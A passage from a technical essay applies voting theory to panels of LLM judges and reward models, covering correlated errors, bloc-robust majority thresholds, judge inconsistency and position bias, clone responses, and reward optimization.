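Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel with about 2.2 effective voters is too strong in general. Kish's formula describes an equally weighted average, and other weights can sometimes cancel a shared error. Suppose one judge's score is q + c and another's is q + 2c, where q is quality and c is the shared error. Twice the first score minus the second is q. This works because the second judge has more of the shared error, and we have to know how much more. If both had the same amount, no weights could remove it without also removing the quality.

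Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate these amounts from the scores. They look for a few hidden factors that could explain why the judges' scores vary together, then treat one factor as quality and the others as shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. They tested the method on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 fairly small models as judges.

On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE always had the lowest error. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote on one dataset. Compared with a plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was about 9%. On the other six datasets, which asked for a classification or a preference, the results depended on the version of the method.

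| Dataset | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor was more accurate than the average on all six, so modelling the correlation can help. CARE-SVD was worse on three. It was also among the rules that did no better than the plain average in Afrin and Shihab's experiment.

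By default, CARE treats the hidden factor that explains the most shared variation as quality. If the judges' shared preference for long answers affects their scores more than their shared perception of quality does, CARE will keep the length bias and remove the quality signal. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human ratings where this seems possible, which would add outside evidence that the judges' scores can't provide.

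Another approach gives more weight to reliable judges. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a separate scale σ_k for each judge k:

$$P_k(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))/\sigma_k}}$$

Training estimates the rewards and the scales together, without human labels. A judge whose preferences fit a single ranking well gets a small σ_k, and one that often contradicts itself gets a large one. The method outperformed plain averaging on benchmarks for generated text, and the scales closely matched a separate measure of how often each judge produced cycles. But a judge can be consistent and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. If most of the panel shares this preference, the fitted ranking will reflect it, and these judges will look reliable.

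The remaining option is to find voters who make different mistakes. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the nine judges' effective number of voters from 2.2 to 3.5. Choosing models from different families may do little to achieve this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was almost the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

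Their formula explains why. If two models accept false statements with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same one with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate judge from the same model family can therefore be a better addition than a less accurate one from another family.

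The same study describes a way to detect some shared errors without labels. Each model judges a statement and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A developer could test preference judges in a similar way by showing them the same two responses in both orders. Two judges that pick the first response each time share a bias.

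### A threshold for blocs

If a developer can't remove the shared errors, a larger required majority can at least protect against blocs of limited size. Suppose a share w of the voters prefer x to y, and any group with a share of up to b may err together. In the worst case, the whole group is among x's supporters and all of its votes on this pair are wrong. Correcting them leaves x with a share of w − b, which is still a majority if

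$$w>\frac{1}{2}+b$$

With nine models and a bloc of three, the majority share w must exceed 5/6, so at least eight models must agree. If the bloc voted with the majority and was wrong, correcting its three votes would reduce an 8–1 majority to 5–4, but would turn a 7–2 majority into a 4–5 minority.

A weaker requirement is that x have a majority among the voters outside the bloc. In the worst case, the whole bloc votes for x, so x has only w − b of the remaining 1 − b, and the condition is w > (1 + b)/2. This requirement ignores the bloc's votes instead of reversing them, which is reasonable if the shared error makes those votes uninformative.

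| Size of the bloc, out of nine | Votes needed if the bloc's votes are wrong | Votes needed if the bloc's votes don't count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | impossible | 8 |

The developer needs to know only how large the bloc could be, not which models form it. The stricter condition can also be combined with the extended Condorcet criterion. If every member of one group of responses beats every member of the rest with a share above 1/2 + b, then the whole first group stays on top in every Kemeny ranking after any bloc of size b is corrected. In the seven-model profile, a bloc of two would require six votes out of seven. B and C each get all seven votes against D, but A gets only five, so D's last place is no longer guaranteed.

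The guarantee for a single pair is harder to protect. Its threshold rises from 1 − 1/m to 1 − 1/m + b, which no share can exceed once b reaches 1/m. With four responses, a bloc of a quarter of the voters raises the threshold to 1, so even a unanimous preference is not enough.

The result depends on a realistic value of b. The developer's name is a poor guide to b, because Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. A better way to estimate it is to test the judges on questions with known answers and count how many tend to be wrong at once. Unanimity among nine judges meets the strict requirement for a bloc of four, but in Kohli's data all nine were wrong together in 29 of their 319 unanimous verdicts on MNLI.

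## When voters, ballots or responses are not fixed

Election rules usually fix in advance who may vote, what counts as a valid ballot and who the candidates are. A developer combining preference models chooses all three and may change them for the next training run. Some of the Kemeny guarantees hold up much better under such changes than others.

### Who gets a vote

In the seven-model profile, A comes first. Suppose the developer adds two more copies of the model that ranks B > C > D > A. A's margin over B falls from 3 to 1, B's margin over C rises to 5, and C's margin over A rises to 3. A's margin over B is now the smallest in the cycle, so the Kemeny ranking becomes B > C > A > D, although none of the original seven models has changed its ranking.

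Each extra copy adds three disagreements to A > B > C > D but only one to B > C > A > D. With c copies, the two rankings have 10 + 3c and 12 + c disagreements, so one copy produces a tie and two are enough to change the winner.

Adding c voters can lower a margin by at most c. So if every member of one group beats every member of the rest by more than c votes, the whole group will still rank above the rest after c voters are added. D loses to the other three by 3, 7 and 7, so adding two voters cannot move it out of last place.

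A developer would notice exact copies, but retrained versions of a model are harder to classify. They share data and design, yet Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differing only in their random seed often disagreed about the best response. One solution is to give each family of models a fixed total weight. If the four copies share the two votes that the original pair had, A stays first. The Kemeny guarantees also hold for weighted votes if each share is measured by weight. Someone still has to define the families, and identical ballots don't prove that two voters are copies, because independent voters may also agree.

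Wang and colleagues ask one judge model to make each comparison eight times and count the verdicts as votes. If the judge has one underlying ranking and makes random errors, the extra votes remove the errors, but the result is still the ranking of one voter.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested whether models behave like this. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, including jokes and moral dilemmas about a runaway car. If a model's choices come from a single ranking with independent noise, and it usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule by more than chance in nearly every task, even when the prompt and presentation order were held constant.

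A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better. By the study's measure, DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9 orderings on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B used one on the dilemmas but 3.1 on the jokes. The mixture is a statistical description, and a model that weighs several criteria at once might produce similar data. If the description is right, one model is more like a small electorate than a single voter. In that case, taking more samples improves the estimate of how often the model uses each ordering but doesn't add opinions from outside the model.

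Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as voters, in place of people or models. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant here, because three principles will agree on a pair of responses more often than many annotators will. But with three equal votes, a response that is more helpful and more honest beats a safer one by two to one, however dangerous it is. The wording of the principles also affects their weights, since splitting helpfulness into "answers the question" and "is easy to follow" gives it two votes out of four. A principle that should work as a veto is better applied as a filter before the vote.

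If the aim is to learn what people want, people have the strongest claim to be the voters. A panel of reward models can misrepresent them even when each model is accurate, because a model trained on ten thousand people's choices gets one vote, the same as a model trained on a hundred people's.

### Judges that contradict themselves

A reward model's scores give a complete ranking, apart from exact ties. But a judge that compares two responses at a time may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If this judge is the whole panel, all three preferences are unanimous, yet every ranking must contradict one of them. So Pareto optimality fails, as does any guarantee that the ranking will follow a large enough majority on a single pair.

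Phung and Hamel's proof of the one-pair threshold assumes that a voter who ranks x above y also ranks x above z or z above y. The three-quarters rule needs the same assumption, but the extended Condorcet criterion doesn't because it depends only on the margins.

We can work out how much the thresholds have to rise. For each triple of responses and each direction around it, find the share of voters whose verdicts form that cycle, and let f be the largest such share. Then

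$$w(x,z)+w(z,y)\ \ge\ w(x,y)-f$$

Putting this into the earlier calculation for one pair gives the condition

$$w(x,y)>1-\frac{1}{m}+\frac{m-2}{m}\,f$$

| Guarantee | What the proof uses | With cyclic ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, Smith, extended Condorcet | which side has the majority | unchanged |
| αMOT | the margins | unchanged |
| Pareto optimality | transitive ballots | fails |
| One pair | transitive ballots | threshold rises by (m − 2)f/m |
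| Three-quarters rule | transitive ballots | threshold rises by f/2 |

With four responses and f = 5%, both thresholds in the last two rows rise from 0.75 to 0.775. With ten responses, the one-pair threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.94. Once f reaches 1/(m − 2), even unanimity is not enough.

The original thresholds need no correction if w(x,y) + w(y,z) + w(z,x) is at most 2 for every triple, in both directions. The proofs use this inequality only for the panel's shares, so a developer can check it on the table of shares, even if some individual ballots are cyclic.

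### How often judges do this

A judge that picked winners by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compares judges on long answers and reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, so the rates over all triples would be lower.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges produced more cycles when they reasoned step by step before comparing two responses, although their accuracy improved.

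Presentation order is a more common source of contradiction. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, swapping the two responses produced errors in 31% of cases on average across eight judges, and in 24% for the most consistent judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 56% of the pairs in one dataset. The bias also varies between judges. On the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever response came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

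Position bias does not always produce cycles. If a program always shows the responses in list order, a judge that always picks the first one will rank them in that order. That ballot is transitive but contains no information about quality.

The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and to treat a changed verdict as a tie, or half a vote for each response. Brocai and Becker (2026) did this with six small models in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. The table gives their results for 200 school texts, which the models compared for ease of reading. "Close" pairs are the quarter that teachers rated most alike, and "far" pairs are the quarter they rated least alike.

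| Judge | Same verdict after swap | Close pairs | Far pairs | A ~ B, B ~ C, but A beats C | A beats B, B beats C, but C ~ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
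| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns show the share of triples with each pattern, where "~" means a tie. The rate of complete cycles was 0.0% for every judge, both here and on a second set of 200 student essays.

The thresholds still hold under the more common pattern. Two voters who rank A > C > B and B > A > C also tie on A and B and on B and C, and both prefer A to C, so a judge with this pattern has the same shares as two consistent voters. Only the pattern in the last column breaks the inequality, by half as much as a complete cycle, and its rate never exceeded 4.9% in either dataset. Judges seem to violate transitivity often, but when they compare each pair in both orders, most of the violations are ties under which the Kemeny thresholds still hold. The models were small and the texts came from schools, so the rates may differ for chatbot answers.

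Brocai and Becker argue that developers worry too much about inconsistency on close pairs. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge recovered the human ranking, while consistency on close pairs correlated at only 0.25. This is reassuring if a roughly correct order is enough, but less so for the Condorcet criterion, under which a majority of one vote can decide first place.

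More responses also bring more cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the list grew when three open models of 7–8 billion parameters ranked hundreds of households for housing or patients for emergency care. If each judge had fixed scores, spaced evenly along a scale, with Bradley–Terry noise, that share would shrink rapidly, because most pairs in a long list would be far apart. At a constant rate of 5%, a list of eight responses, which has 56 triples, would contain about three cyclic triples per judge.

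The same study shows that a judge can be consistent within one run and still give a different ranking in the next. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets but never the most stable ranking. Qwen had the most stable ranking on all four and the most cycles on three. A panel with the same members may therefore cast different ballots from one run to the next, and counting cycles within a run will not reveal the change.

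### Ballots with gaps

Most preference datasets contain no complete rankings. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as 5,323 prompts with 10,461 distinct responses, just under two per prompt. With two responses, the Kemeny rule is a majority vote, so the results about cycles and thresholds add nothing. With four annotators, the vote can tie.

With more responses and different annotators for each pair, it becomes unclear how to measure a margin. Suppose 20 people compare A with B and prefer A by 12 to 8, four people prefer B to C by 3 to 1, and five people prefer C to A by 4 to 1. The margins are 4, 2 and 3, so the Kemeny rule overrides the majority for B over C and returns C > A > B. If we use shares instead, so that each pair counts equally, A over B has the smallest majority, at 60%. The rule then returns B > C > A, so the winner under raw margins depends on how many people labelled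 each pair.

The extended Condorcet criterion avoids this problem because it depends only on which response wins each comparison, but it needs every comparison between the two groups. A missing pair counts as a tie, and a single tie removes the guarantee. Ten annotators who each rank five responses are therefore more useful for an audit than the same number of judgements scattered over many pairs and people.

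### Adding, removing and copying responses

Removing D from the seven-model profile necessarily leaves A > B > C. D lies outside the Smith set, and the Kemeny winner never depends on candidates outside that set. Removing a losing candidate inside the set, however, can change the winner. C beats A, so a safety filter that deletes B would change the winner from A to C.

Copies of a response can have the same effect. If four nearly identical responses replace A and every voter ranks them next to one another, each copy beats B by 3 and loses to C by 1.

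| Order | Majorities it goes against | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| four copies of A > B > C | C over each copy | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| C > four copies of A > B | B over C | 3 |
| B > C > four copies of A | each copy over B | 4 × 3 = 12 |

Because of the copies, C now wins instead of A. With three copies, the first two orders tie. Copying C four times instead puts B first, while copying B changes nothing. In general, copying a response multiplies every margin that involves it, so the number of copies acts as a weight on those comparisons.

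Sampling makes this likely because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model's probability tends to concentrate around a few kinds of answer, each of which can be worded in many ways. If a model gives answer A half the time, a list of eight samples will contain four versions of it on average. The number of versions depends on the model's output probabilities and on how the developer filters the samples, and neither should affect how much people's preferences count.

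Merging exact copies, ranking the merged list and then putting the copies back solves the problem completely for exact copies. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this efficiently for any rule that treats candidates alike, even when groups of copies lie inside larger groups. Some rules don't need this step. One is ranked pairs, which Wang and colleagues use as a shortcut for Kemeny and which handles copies better than exact Kemeny does. In the example, ranked pairs still puts a copy of A first, because it fixes A over B and B over C before it considers the smaller margin of C over A.

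*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two candidates are to being copies by the share of voters who rank another candidate between them. With four or more candidates, ranked pairs and two other rules that ignore exact copies can still change their winner when one of the two is removed, even if this share is arbitrarily small. In real data from Scottish elections, skating competitions and small juries, however, removing one of two candidates was less likely to change the winner the closer the two were to being copies.

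The measure can also help to find near-copies. In any profile, the share of voters who separate a pair averages (m − 2)/m over all pairs, or 75% for eight responses. A pair that only 5% of voters separate is therefore suspicious, although voters may also rank two different responses next to each other. The test can also miss copies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes paraphrases that keep the meaning but reverse a reward model's preference, so a panel of such models may rank two versions of one answer far apart.

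### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Trained reward models have the same weakness. Without copies, Bradley–Terry training on the seven-model profile puts B first, because B has the highest Borda score. With four copies of A, and the votes between copies evenly split, B falls behind C and every copy of A: C has 25 points, each copy of A has 23.5 and B has 20.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a remedy that does not require anyone to decide which responses are copies. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight q(x) of a response is the fraction of the space that lies closer to x than to any other response on the list. Training then minimizes

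$$L_q(r)=-\sum_{x\neq y}q(x)\,q(y)\,w(x,y)\,\ln P(x\succ y)$$

plus a small penalty on large rewards.

In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square with responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a new response is added at (0.9,1), very close to the third, it gets a weight of 0.395 and the third's weight falls to 0.025. Together the two have 0.42, not much more than the third had alone, and the other weights hardly change. They prove that if people's rewards vary smoothly across the space and the data give the true share for every pair, adding a sufficiently close copy changes the learned rewards arbitrarily little, a property the ordinary loss doesn't have.

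They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the data moved the highest reward from romance to art under ordinary training. Under weighted training, the rewards for the three topics stayed about the same. The test used one prompt and deliberately added copies, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

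The weighted reward model still follows a weighted Borda count. In the seven-model profile, if the four copies of A share a quarter of the total weight and B, C and D get a quarter each, B again comes first, even though five of the seven models rank A above B.

The same weights also work with the Kemeny rule. If we multiply each margin by q(x)q(y), the four narrow majorities for C over the copies count as one, and a copy of A comes first again. The weights don't change who wins a comparison, so the extended Condorcet criterion still holds. For a single pair, we can repeat the earlier proof, dividing the saving from each move by the weight of the response that moves. The threshold becomes

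$$w(x,y)>1-\frac{q(x)+q(y)}{2}$$

With equal weights, this is 1 − 1/m, as before. B and D each have a quarter of the weight, so their threshold stays at 0.75 however many copies of A there are. Without the weights, the three extra copies would raise it to 0.857.

Choosing the space is difficult because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee depends on the representation, the distance measure and the range of possible responses. A representation based on wording might treat "take the tablets with food" and "never take the tablets with food" as nearly identical. Weighting by area also favours unusual responses, since a rambling, off-topic answer has few neighbours and so represents a large region. If such an answer loses to all the others, it can't affect the winner in the Kemeny version, but it can in the Borda version, because every other response's score then depends heavily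 on how often voters prefer that response to the off-topic one.

### Responses that no voter has ranked

Training a language model against the combined reward changes the list of responses again. In the standard formulation, which Halpern and colleagues set out, training balances a high reward against staying close to the original model. With unlimited flexibility, the trained model would produce response y with probability

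$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where π_base is the original model's probability and β is the strength of the optimization. At β = 20, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 7.4. At β = 50 the factor is 148. A small mistake in the reward can therefore have a large effect on what the model writes.

A strongly optimized model also often produces responses that the original model almost never produced. No voter has ranked these responses, so the reward model's scores for them may be wrong even where all the voters would have agreed.

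One option is to ask the panel about fresh responses at each training step, as Wang and colleagues do with their judge. With a panel of voters and the exact Kemeny rule, every guarantee would hold for the current list of responses. But the rewards can change with the list. If each response gets a reward of 0.1 for every response ranked below it, A gets 0.3 and C gets 0.1 in the seven-model profile. When the model does not produce B, C gets 0.2 and A gets 0.1. Training would therefore favor A over C or C over A depending on whether B was in the sample.

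Cycles can also make the winning response keep changing during training. Suppose A wins at first and training makes it more common. Once the list contains four versions of A for each version of B and C, C comes first. When C has the same four-to-one lead, B comes first, and when B has it, A wins again. The three orders tie only when A, B and C appear in the ratio 3:1:3.

That ratio is also the *maximal lottery* for this profile. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for AI alignment. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that no alternative wins more often than it loses, on average, against a response drawn from the lottery. Here it gives A 3/7, B 1/7 and C 3/7. Exact copies of A would only split A's 3/7, but near-copies can still change the result. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery directly, by having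 it compete against other versions of itself. This method needs no ranking, so it does not have to overrule one of the majorities in a cycle. But it does require comparisons between new responses, and in practice a trained preference model has to predict which one people would prefer.
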